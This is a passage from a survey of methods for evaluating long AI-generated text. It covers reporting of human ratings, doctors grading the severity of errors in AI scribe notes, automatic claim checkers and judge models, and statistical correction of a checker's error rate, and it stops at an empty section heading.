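The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Papers most often used three raters, followed by two. Of the papers with more than one rater, 51 percent reported agreement between raters. This is better than the 12 out of 33 (36 percent) in the earlier survey, although the two surveys cover different tasks.

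A power analysis works out in advance how many texts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose scores for single summaries have a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two systems at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the systems summarize different documents, each needs about 250 rated summaries. The median sample in Mei's survey was 170 texts. Splitting 170 texts between two systems gives less than a 40 percent chance of detecting the difference. Having both systems summarize the same documents usually reduces the number needed, but researchers still have to do the calculation to know whether their sample is large enough.

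Human rating is also becoming less common in papers on long generated text. Mei and colleagues used language models to sort all 9,172 papers from these conferences between 2023 and 2025. Papers on long generated text rose from about 30 percent of the total to 50 percent, while those that also had human ratings stayed at around 20 percent of the total. Their counts imply that people rated the output in 61 percent of the long-text papers in 2023, 66 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. The sorting wasn't very accurate, and a fifth of the papers they checked by hand didn't belong, but the drop from 2024 to 2025 is large enough that it is probably real. Half the papers they read by hand used judge models.

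Researchers increasingly need human ratings to test those judge models, and Mei and colleagues argue that this calls for higher standards. They saw no clear improvement in reporting among the papers that used ratings this way.

Mei and colleagues' main advice is to report the 20 details wherever they apply, which for most studies should mean 15 or 16. A paper should explain which qualities the raters judged and why, how the researchers chose the number of texts, who the raters were, and how the researchers found, trained and paid them. It should also give the agreement between raters, the number of texts used to calculate it, how the researchers settled disagreements, and some measure of uncertainty. If the questions or scales differ from those in earlier studies, the paper should explain why. They argue that most of this fits in one paragraph, with the instructions and screenshots in an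 appendix.

They offer a paragraph about their own study as an example to follow. In it, they report 73 percent agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section reports 81 percent and 0.51. They did publish their annotations, whereas only two of the 44 papers in Krishna's survey that had people rate long summaries had released the raw ratings.

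## Clinicians grading the severity of errors in medical notes

A wrong restaurant name and a wrong dose each count as one error in a medical note, but only the wrong dose is likely to hurt anyone. Some researchers who test AI-written notes have therefore asked doctors to grade each error by the harm it could do, which is one way to set the weights that Krishna and Wanner left open. Such grading is still uncommon. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

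Many of these notes come from AI scribes, programs that turn a doctor-patient conversation into a draft of the medical record. The doctor is supposed to check the draft before signing it.

### Five doctors, the same notes, different errors

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) is an early study in which five family doctors listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five versions of the note for each. Models built on BART wrote four of the versions, and the doctor in the recording wrote the fifth, though the raters didn't know that. The raters then listed each note's incorrect statements and omissions, and marked an error as critical if it would lead to medico-legal liability. In the training examples, recording 16 bowel movements a day instead of 6 is critical, but recording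 a Chinese takeaway instead of a Mexican one isn't.

The models' notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, compared with 1.3 and 3.9 in the doctors' notes. (BART is long out of date, so these figures are only history.)

The raters agreed moderately on how many incorrect statements a note contained (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54) and less on how many omissions it had (0.37). On omissions, one pair of doctors had an alpha of −0.02. Moramarco and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since some doctors write down everything and others only the most important facts. They don't report how well the raters agreed on which errors were critical.

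Some disagreements were about what a doctor may infer. One human-written note said that a patient with diabetes didn't check their blood sugar at home. The patient hadn't said so, and the doctor had apparently inferred it from the patient's statement that the diabetes was well controlled. Three of the five raters marked this as incorrect, while the other two and the clinician who supervised the study found nothing wrong.

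### Edit distance did about as well as BERTScore

The study also compared the raters' findings with 18 automatic scores, including Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The team used three references: the rater's corrected version of the note, the consulting doctor's note, and the notes the rater took while listening.

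The table gives Spearman's rho, with signs set so that a higher figure always means a better score. The last two columns average each score over the three references.

| Score | Correction time, corrected note as reference | Correction time, doctor's note as reference | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
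| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

These correlations are much higher than most of those in the news studies, but using the corrected note as the reference inflates them. The corrected note differs from the original only where a doctor changed something, so comparing the two largely measures the corrections themselves. No such reference exists for a new note. When the consulting doctor's note is the reference instead, ROUGE-1's correlation with correction time drops by almost half. The team didn't separate the references for the error counts, so those correlations are probably inflated for every score too.

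Longer notes have more room for mistakes, and the number of sentences in a note had a correlation of 0.52 with incorrect statements. That was stronger than the correlation for ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L and about as strong as the one for BERTScore.

ROUGE tracked errors better when the team kept the highest score from the three references and separated precision from recall. ROUGE-L precision then correlated at 0.75 with incorrect statements, and ROUGE-L recall correlated at 0.69 with omissions. This makes sense if the highest score usually came from the corrected note, because words the doctor deleted lower precision and words the doctor added lower recall.

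None of these scores accounts for severity. Changing 6 bowel movements to 16 takes one character edit, while changing "Mexican" to "Chinese" takes seven, so Levenshtein distance penalizes the harmless error more.

### Major and minor errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 50 doctors checked 450 notes, nearly all written by GPT-4 and mostly from the same mock consultations. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of a note, then looked for relevant details the note had left out. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

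| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 107 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 1,426 |

Clinicians graded 44 percent of hallucinations as major, compared with 17 percent of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they still made up more than three-quarters of the major errors.

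Omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations, with about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note. The percentages in the third column differ only by a factor of about two because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which was almost four times the number in the notes, the denominator for hallucinations.

Counting omissions can change which system looks better. Asgari and colleagues tried many prompts on batches of 25 notes. One of the two best prompts produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, while the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Someone who checked only for false statements would have preferred the first prompt, though by only one error.

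The researchers, who all worked for the scribe company Tortus AI, also suggest that their best prompts beat human note-takers. This comparison is unfair because they count only major errors in the model's notes, while the counts for doctors' notes, taken from Moramarco's study, include minor errors. The notes clinicians wrote for the researchers' own study contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

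### How common are omissions?

Omissions were also the most common error in other studies, though by very different margins. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents found 127 errors in 44 notes from two commercial scribes. Omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written summaries of patient records.

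A note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation, so an omission is an error only if the missing detail mattered. The count therefore depends heavily on the standard used. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three current commercial scribes and had language models look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. By their strict standard, 31.3 percent of the notes contained an error, and omissions made up only 23.1 percent of the errors. When they reviewed a sample of possible errors again, they confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one.

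In a study with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. That result doesn't support a plausible idea Biro and colleagues had proposed earlier, that doctors may find omissions hardest to catch because they have to remember what the patient said instead of noticing something wrong on the page.

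### Writing the grades

A severity scale first needs a definition of harm. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, had four doctors grade every error in notes from seven scribes on this scale:

1. Not relevant.
2. Negligible, such as a brand name in place of the generic drug name.
3. Somewhat relevant, because it alters details that a doctor might consider in diagnosis or treatment.
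4. Very relevant, because it could delay a diagnosis or affect treatment.
5. Fatal, because the misunderstanding could lead to death.

The doctors graded omissions and false statements on the same scale. About 18 percent of hallucinations and other false statements got an average grade of 4 or more, compared with 5.3 percent of omissions. But omissions were 84 percent of all errors, so they still made up 60 percent of those with an average grade of 4 or more.

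Asgari's team graded harm on a different scale, adapted from safety rules for medical devices, that also considers how many patients an error could affect. An error that could kill one patient is "major", and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". The team then combined this grade with how often the error occurred, because a rare error can carry less overall risk than a less serious one that appears in most notes.

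The PDSQI-9, a rating form for AI summaries of medical records, grades the whole summary instead of each error. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how nine specialists, including physicians and software developers, revised the form over three rounds. Most of its nine questions use a scale from 1 to 5, with a written definition for each score. The table has shortened versions of two of these questions.

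| Grade | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The notes support every statement | No omission that matters or might matter |
| 4 | A statement has the wrong source or date, but the diagnosis and treatment are right | Only omissions that might matter |
| 3 | A statement comes from the notes but appears in the wrong context | One omission that matters |
| 2 | One major error that distorts or invents a fact | One omission that matters and several that might |
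| 1 | Several major errors | More than one omission that matters |

An omission matters if the missing information would prompt the reader to act. For example, if a specialist recommends a bone scan and leaves it to the family doctor to arrange, a summary for the family doctor has to include the recommendation. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, omitting it is less serious. Under the form's instructions, raters also don't penalize a summary for repeating a mistake in the original notes, so the ratings measure faithfulness to the notes rather than factual accuracy.

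Raters need practice with these definitions. Before the PDSQI-9 study, three senior physicians scored three example summaries and used them in a live training session. The raters then had practice days and scored three more examples. They started scoring for the study only once they agreed. The doctors in Asgari's study took a short course and had to pass a quiz.

Written definitions seem to help graders agree a lot more, although the clearest test used language models rather than clinicians. Two models that graded the importance of the same medical details without written definitions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, compared with 0.66 for a pair that used a rubric. Fox and colleagues warn that the two comparisons used different models and different details, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the rubric.

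Studies differ in how they settle disagreements between graders. Asgari's team asked a senior clinician to decide, Biro's reviewers discussed each case until they agreed, and Fox's team took the lower grade. Draper's team averaged the four doctors' grades, which can hide one doctor's warning. If one doctor grades an error 5 and the other three grade it 3, the average is 3.5, below the study's cut-off for a severe error. The first doctor may be mistaken or may be the only one who noticed a dangerous drug interaction, so discussing such a case would be better than averaging the grades.

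### Two notes in opposite orders

Once doctors have graded the errors, researchers still have to combine the grades into a score. Suppose that two notes each contain 20 statements:

- Note A has one error. It says "no drug allergies", although the patient described a life-threatening reaction to penicillin (grade 5).
- Note B has four errors. Each gives a brand name in place of a generic drug name (grade 2).

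The average in the table counts a correct statement as 0. Draper and colleagues use two totals. The linear score adds up the grades, and the exponential score adds up eʷ − e across the errors, where w is the grade of each error. Lower is better in every row except the first.

| Rule | Note A | Note B | Better note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 95% | 80% | A |
| Average grade per statement | 0.25 | 0.40 | A |
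| Linear score | 5 | 8 | A |
| Exponential score | 146 | 19 | B |
| Worst error | 5 | 2 | B |

The average is better for the note that could kill the patient. If Note A had left out the allergy instead of denying it, all its statements could be true, which would give it 100 percent in the first row.

Scoring a note by its worst error avoids this, but it can't distinguish a note with one fatal error from a note with five. Because the score depends on a single grade, one harsh rater can also give an otherwise good note a bad score. The exponential score is a compromise, in which a grade 5 error counts as much as 31 grade 2 errors. Draper and colleagues chose the formula because serious errors do disproportionate harm, but the number 31 doesn't come from patient data, and another formula could rank some notes differently. They also warn that nobody has validated a pass mark for their score.

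The PDSQI-9's accuracy scale works much like a worst-error rule, since one major error limits a summary to a 2 no matter how many other statements are correct. It would rank Note B above Note A.

### Agreement on errors and on their severity

The PDSQI-9 study reports two very different figures for how reliably physicians rated AI-written summaries. Seven physicians made 779 ratings of 200 summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller models, some of which the researchers had told to include errors. (The paper refers to 779 summaries, but that is the number of ratings.) The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between summaries with the noise in the ratings. It was 0.87 overall, which the researchers call strong, while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58. For accuracy alone, the ICC was 0.79 and alpha was 0.39.

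The ICC describes the reliability of the average of several raters, whereas alpha describes how well individual raters agree. By the formula for averaged raters, five raters with an alpha of 0.39 should have an average reliability of about 0.76 when their ratings are combined, close to the 0.79 the study found. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should therefore rely on the alpha of 0.39.

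The same calculation explains an even larger gap in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026). Thirty-one raters, nearly all physicians, judged summaries of 30 discharge letters, mostly by answering yes-or-no questions about layout and content. The median kappa between pairs of raters was 0.36, but the ICC was 0.945. Deschepper attributes the gap partly to the large number of "yes" answers, but averaging 31 raters whose individual agreement is 0.36 would by itself give a reliability of about 0.95. Raters agreed least on medication, where the summaries also contained the most hallucinations.

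These studies don't separate finding an error from grading it. Fox's census of scribes comes closer to doing so. Two clinicians each checked a different sample of the errors that the language models had confirmed. They accepted 32 of the 33 errors as real, but their severity grades matched the written rubric's for only 25 of those 32 and were one grade away for the other seven.

The figure for agreement on the presence of an error is much higher than the one for severity, but it is less impressive than it seems. One of the clinicians also saw nine possible errors that the models had rejected, and accepted all nine. A rater who accepts almost everything will agree with almost any list of errors. The severity scale had only three grades, so random grades would be within one step of each other 78 percent of the time. The two clinicians never graded the same error, so the figures don't show how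 well they would agree with each other.

Lin and colleagues built a program that lists sentences from a patient's record that a summary may have wrongly left out, and had two clinicians judge the 250 omissions it listed for summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both clinicians considered 71 of the omissions clinically meaningful, and only one did for another 70. If each clinician was alone in accepting about half of those 70, their kappa was about 0.43. In a separate task, two clinicians judged whether a summary covered the content of each of 300 sentences, and their weighted kappa was 0.65. The two values aren't directly comparable because the sentences and the type of kappa differ, but they again suggest that doctors agree more on what a note contains than on whether a missing detail matters.

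### When it takes a doctor

Anyone with the transcript can spot some errors in medical notes without medical training, such as a dose that doesn't match what the doctor said. Two of the scribes in Fox's census described physical examinations in notes from telephone calls. In one of those calls, the clinician had said that an examination wasn't possible.

Expertise matters more when a rater has to decide whether an inference is reasonable, whether a missing detail was important, or what could happen if another doctor acted on the note. Trained non-clinicians could mark every mismatch, and doctors could grade only those. This would save doctors' time, but a layperson might not recognize that a missing symptom changes the diagnosis. None of these studies had laypeople and doctors rate the same notes, so they don't show how many serious errors this would miss.

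The raters may not need to be senior doctors. In the PDSQI-9 study, physicians with one to five years of postgraduate experience gave scores that didn't differ significantly from those of physicians with at least ten years. But the comparison covered only 48 summaries, too few to rule out a real difference.

The main cost is doctors' time. Junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes to read the records and rate one summary with the PDSQI-9, so 779 ratings take roughly 140 hours. Moramarco's five raters spent about 30 hours each. Asgari's team paid each doctor £5 per note, or £4,500 for two doctors to check all 450 notes, excluding the time senior clinicians spent settling disputes.

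## Automatic claim checkers and judge models in place of raters

Checking a long text claim by claim takes hours of human work, so researchers now use programs for much of it. A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, often the whole text at once. A claim checker splits the text into claims, tests each one against evidence and reports the share that passed. Judge models labelled short answers more accurately than ROUGE did, but they have much more to check in a long one.

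### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a design that many later checkers follow:

1. A language model splits the text into "atomic facts", which are claims with one piece of information each. For example, "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims, about her birthplace, her profession and her prizes.
2. For each claim, a search program finds relevant passages in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
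3. A language model reads the passages and the claim, and answers "True" or "False".
4. The score is the share of claims that the source supports, calculated like Krishna and colleagues' score for clauses.

A system's score is the average over its texts, leaving out any request it refused to answer.

Freelancers did the first round of checking, on biographies of 183 people written by three systems. Some corrected the automatic splitting of the text into claims. Others then compared each claim with Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two freelancers labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 percent of it, depending on the system. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about $4 to check.

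The table compares the human scores with some of the automatic ones.

| Labels from | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT, no evidence | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages and a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

(The second test hides each word of a claim in turn and measures how well Wikipedia's text predicts it.)

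When given no evidence to check against, ChatGPT accepted far too many claims. A checker can get the overall score nearly right while labelling individual claims badly. Random guessing came within 8.3 points of the human score for two of the three systems because their true scores were near 50. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled individual claims more accurately than LLaMA did, but it mostly erred by accepting false claims, which raised the score. LLaMA made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

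The abstract of Min and colleagues' paper reports an error below 2 percent. That figure uses the best version of the checker for each of three systems, and in the table that supports this claim, no single version stayed below 2 points for all three. Someone testing a new system wouldn't know which version to choose, so Min and colleagues recommend running two and reporting how well they agree.

Like other scores of this kind, FActScore doesn't penalize omissions, so a system can raise its score by refusing difficult requests or writing less.

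### SAFE

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the method beyond biographies in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), also splits a text into claims. It then rewrites each claim to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie", and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a Google query and uses the results to write the next one. After a few searches, it labels the claim supported or not supported.

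To keep short answers from scoring too well, the study combined precision with a form of recall. If a text has T claims, S of them supported, and readers want about K supported claims, then

- precision = S ÷ T
- recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1.

The final score, F1@K, combines precision and recall in the same way as ROUGE's F1. If K is 20, an answer whose only claim is true has a precision of 1 but an F1@20 of only about 0.10.

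Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with the human labels from the FActScore study on about 16,000 claims and found that they agreed 72 percent of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and decided that SAFE was right in 76, the human raters in 19 and neither in 5. SAFE cost about $0.19 per text, compared with $4 for human raters.

This made SAFE look better than people, but the freelancers had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. A true claim missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a human mistake, even if the freelancer had followed the instructions. The study is good evidence that a cheap checker could compete with freelancers in 2024, but it doesn't show how SAFE would compare with experts who had the same search engine.

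### Changing the evidence or the judge

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows how much a checker's scores depend on its source of evidence. The researchers scored biographies with VeriScore, a later checker that extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence. When they checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long biographies, and the models' ranking changed. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

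VeriScore was inconsistent even in splitting responses into claims. When the researchers ran it twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the labels. The untrained base model's accuracy rose from 41.6 to 46.6 percent, but the two models that had done much worse than the others still did. A change of judge can therefore alter many individual labels without changing the ranking of models whose scores are far apart.

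Two of the researchers also checked 300 of VeriScore's claims by hand. They agreed with each other on 78 percent, and VeriScore matched their verdict on 84 percent of those. Claims on which two people agree are probably easier, so the higher figure doesn't mean that VeriScore was better than a person. Most of its mistakes were claims it wrongly rejected. Among the claims the researchers agreed on, it was right on 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

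The untrained model's biographies had a precision of about 35 percent. If the rates from the hand check applied to them, their true precision would be 0.97 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65, or about 57 percent. This is a rough illustration, since the 300 claims in the hand check also came from other models and kinds of question.

An answer can also score high on factuality when its claims are true but irrelevant. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about such a person and then offered general facts about garden designers. The factuality part of its score was 0.93 out of 1. When the researchers filtered out claims judged irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions for models that wrote long answers. But only 55 percent of the claims removed were actually irrelevant, so these drops are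 probably too large.

### Checkers that disagree

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested two OpenAI models and three MiniCheck models as checkers on 11 collections of human-labelled claims. The best two, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, averaged 77.4 and 76.2 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of supported and unsupported claims that a checker labels correctly. The MiniCheck family also did fairly well when Mujahid and colleagues reworded long summaries.

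But the two checkers often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia found that, on 5 of 14 datasets (counting the four parts of one collection separately), both checkers flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one had flagged. On one set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and rejected 53 percent of the unsupported ones, while the other checker did almost the reverse. Developers looking for a system's typical errors could therefore end up fixing different problems depending on which checker they use.

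Errors in labelling single claims can grow when researchers score whole texts. Godbole and Jia found that, in summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points. It underestimated the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points.

Like ROUGE, the checkers tended to favor claims that shared wording with the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their bigrams that appeared in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They also rejected many supported claims that shared little wording with it. The checkers can therefore overrate a system that copies the source but changes one word, and underrate one that paraphrases accurately.

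### Real corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether scores respond to facts. They compared the scores of summaries that contained an error with those of versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without changing the facts. A good score should rise after a correction and stay about the same after GPT-4's edits.

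QuestEval, a question-answering score, didn't rise meaningfully when the researchers corrected errors in the summaries. Several other scores rose, but they also changed a lot after harmless edits. Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised its score as much as fixing the error. Some scores also rose when the researchers added sentences with no content. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge model, was the most reliable of the six methods. It gave higher scores to the corrected summaries, and its scores changed little after the other edits.

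In another test, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary hard if the classifier was confident and wrong. All six methods did worse on hard summaries, which suggests they partly relied on the same features. Labelling mistakes may also explain part of the drop. If a human label is wrong, a sensible prediction will seem wrong too, so the hard group probably contains more than its share of mislabelled summaries.

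GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. It sometimes relied on what it already knew instead of the source. When given altered Wikipedia articles with two claims, one that matched the altered article and one that was true in the real world, it wrongly scored the real-world claim higher in 3.1 percent of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported claim in only 0.2 percent of cases. The error rate is low, but it matters for documents that contain surprising or recent information. For example, a judge model might accept a summary that replaces an unusual dose with the standard one.

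Judge models show other biases when they compare two answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that early judge models often changed their choice when the order of the answers changed, and that some preferred longer answers even when the extra text only repeated earlier points. Judging one claim at a time avoids the order problem, but the model still relies on its own knowledge.

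Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, also found a judge model, GPT-4, the most reliable overall. They compared several types of hallucination score on dialogue and question answering, using responses from 37 language models, but they compared the scores with human labels only on two existing collections, not on the outputs of those 37 models. GPT-4 averaged 0.74 on weighted F1, which averages the F1 for faithful and hallucinated responses according to how common each is. Random guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. GPT-4's score ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across five sets of responses.

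Kulkarni and colleagues found that two other scores labelled every response a hallucination. Most responses were hallucinated, so the labels were usually correct, and on some of the dialogues the two scores seemed to agree well with the more accurate ones. They would have been useless on a collection of mostly faithful responses. The study covered short responses only, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would judge long ones.

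### True statements in a false order

A text can mislead readers even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a patient stopped taking a blood thinner and then had a stroke. A summary that mentions the stroke first suggests that the patient stopped the drug because of the stroke. A program that checks "the patient stopped taking the drug" and "the patient had a stroke" separately will accept both.

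Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie from such cases. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had GPT-4o-mini split each into events, and shuffled the events. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. They set the difficulty by varying the share of event pairs in the wrong order, which was 80 to 90 percent in the easiest version and 5 to 15 percent in the hardest.

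They also included accurate summaries that used flashbacks or otherwise told events out of order. To pass, a checker had to work out when the events happened, because comparing the order of sentences wasn't enough.

The table shows the AUROC, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
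| ROUGE-2 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

FActScore did no better than guessing and slightly worse than ROUGE-2. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, did much better when it read the whole text, so splitting the text removed the information it needed. Zheng and colleagues also built a checker that tests the order of events as well as the facts, and it beat the other splitting methods by more than 8 points. GPT-4o-mini was small even then, and a current model would probably judge whole texts better. But a stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore if the claims it receives leave out the order of events.

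### Newer judge models

Splitting text into claims before checking it is still common. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses four claim checkers and runs them all on GPT-5.4, so that differences between their scores don't come from the underlying model.

With stronger models, splitting text into separate claims may no longer improve accuracy much. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looked for factual errors in scientific peer reviews. GPT-5.5 reached an AUROC of 67.8 when it judged whole comments, compared with 67.5 for a checker that split them into premises. The test contained only 65 errors, and the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −8.9 to +7.6 points, so either method could be better. Both were far too inaccurate to replace scientists. Splitting still shows a reader which statement failed.

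Judge models do better on narrow questions when given the evidence. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), GPT-4o checked whether a text contained a given fact. It agreed with one rater on 88 percent of checks and with the other on 84 percent, while the two raters agreed with each other on 92 percent. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with three raters who had a reference answer and used no outside knowledge. The model matched their majority verdict in 83 of 100 cases.

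On graded scales, judge models can agree on a ranking but use very different standards. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two of the paper's authors and three judge models scored 73 claims from 1 to 5.

| Compared with the first rater | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Second rater | 58% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% |

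All three models ranked the three tested systems in the same order as the first rater. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the top system an average of 4.42, while the rater gave it 2.71. Any of the models could therefore have replaced the rater for ranking the systems, but not for setting a pass mark.

### Correcting a checker's error rate

A small sample of human ratings can show how often a checker is wrong, and researchers can then correct its results. They need two rates from the sample: the share of false claims that the checker catches (c) and the share of true claims that it wrongly flags (w). If e is the real share of false claims, then

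share flagged = c × e + w × (1 − e).

The first part is the false claims it catches and the second is the true claims it flags by mistake. Solving for e gives

e = (share flagged − w) ÷ (c − w).

Suppose a fairly good checker catches 80 percent of false claims, wrongly flags 5 percent of true ones, and flags 10 percent of all claims. The real error rate is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, about 67 are false, and the checker flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 true claims, so nearly half of its 100 flags are wrong.

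Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. It works only if the checker flags false claims more often than true ones. If the two rates are close, the formula divides by a number near zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable.

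The next table keeps the share of flagged claims at 10 percent and changes the other two rates.

| False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 3% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 8% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0% |

Small changes in the rate of wrong flags matter most when errors are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out for harmful posts. If only 1 percent of claims are false, a checker that catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims flags about 5.9 percent of all claims. Catching every false claim would raise that figure only to about 6 percent, while halving the rate of wrong flags would lower it to about 3.4 percent.

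Researchers therefore have to measure both rates on the kind of text they want to score. The checkers in Godbole and Jia's study wrongly rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed from the source. If researchers measure the rates on a system that copies the source's wording and apply them to one that paraphrases, w will be too low, and they will count errors the second system didn't make.

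Godbole and Jia tried this kind of transfer. They measured Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's two rates on one system's outputs, used the formula to correct its results for five other systems, and repeated this with each system in turn. The table shows how far the estimated error rates were from the human ones, in percentage points.

| Task | No correction | Formula | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
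| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four tasks, partly because some systems made too few false claims for a good estimate of c. When Godbole and Jia took the rates from the most accurate system alone, the average error on the CNN/DailyMail summaries rose to 65.6 points. They advise against taking the rates from the system with the fewest errors.

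The method in the last column did better. It adjusts the checker's cutoff score for accepting a claim until the share of claims the checker flags in the sample is as close as possible to the share the raters flagged. The checker must give a numerical score, not just a verdict.

Current studies still have to assume that a judge model's error rates on hand-labelled examples apply to other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two peer-review comments made a similar point. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample included no pairs in which people had written both comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the rates hold for such pairs.

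Human mistakes also affect the correction. If a checker catches a false claim that the rater missed, the sample counts the checker's correct flag as an error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for this if the raters' error rates are known, but those rates have to be measured too.

### How much 300 human ratings add

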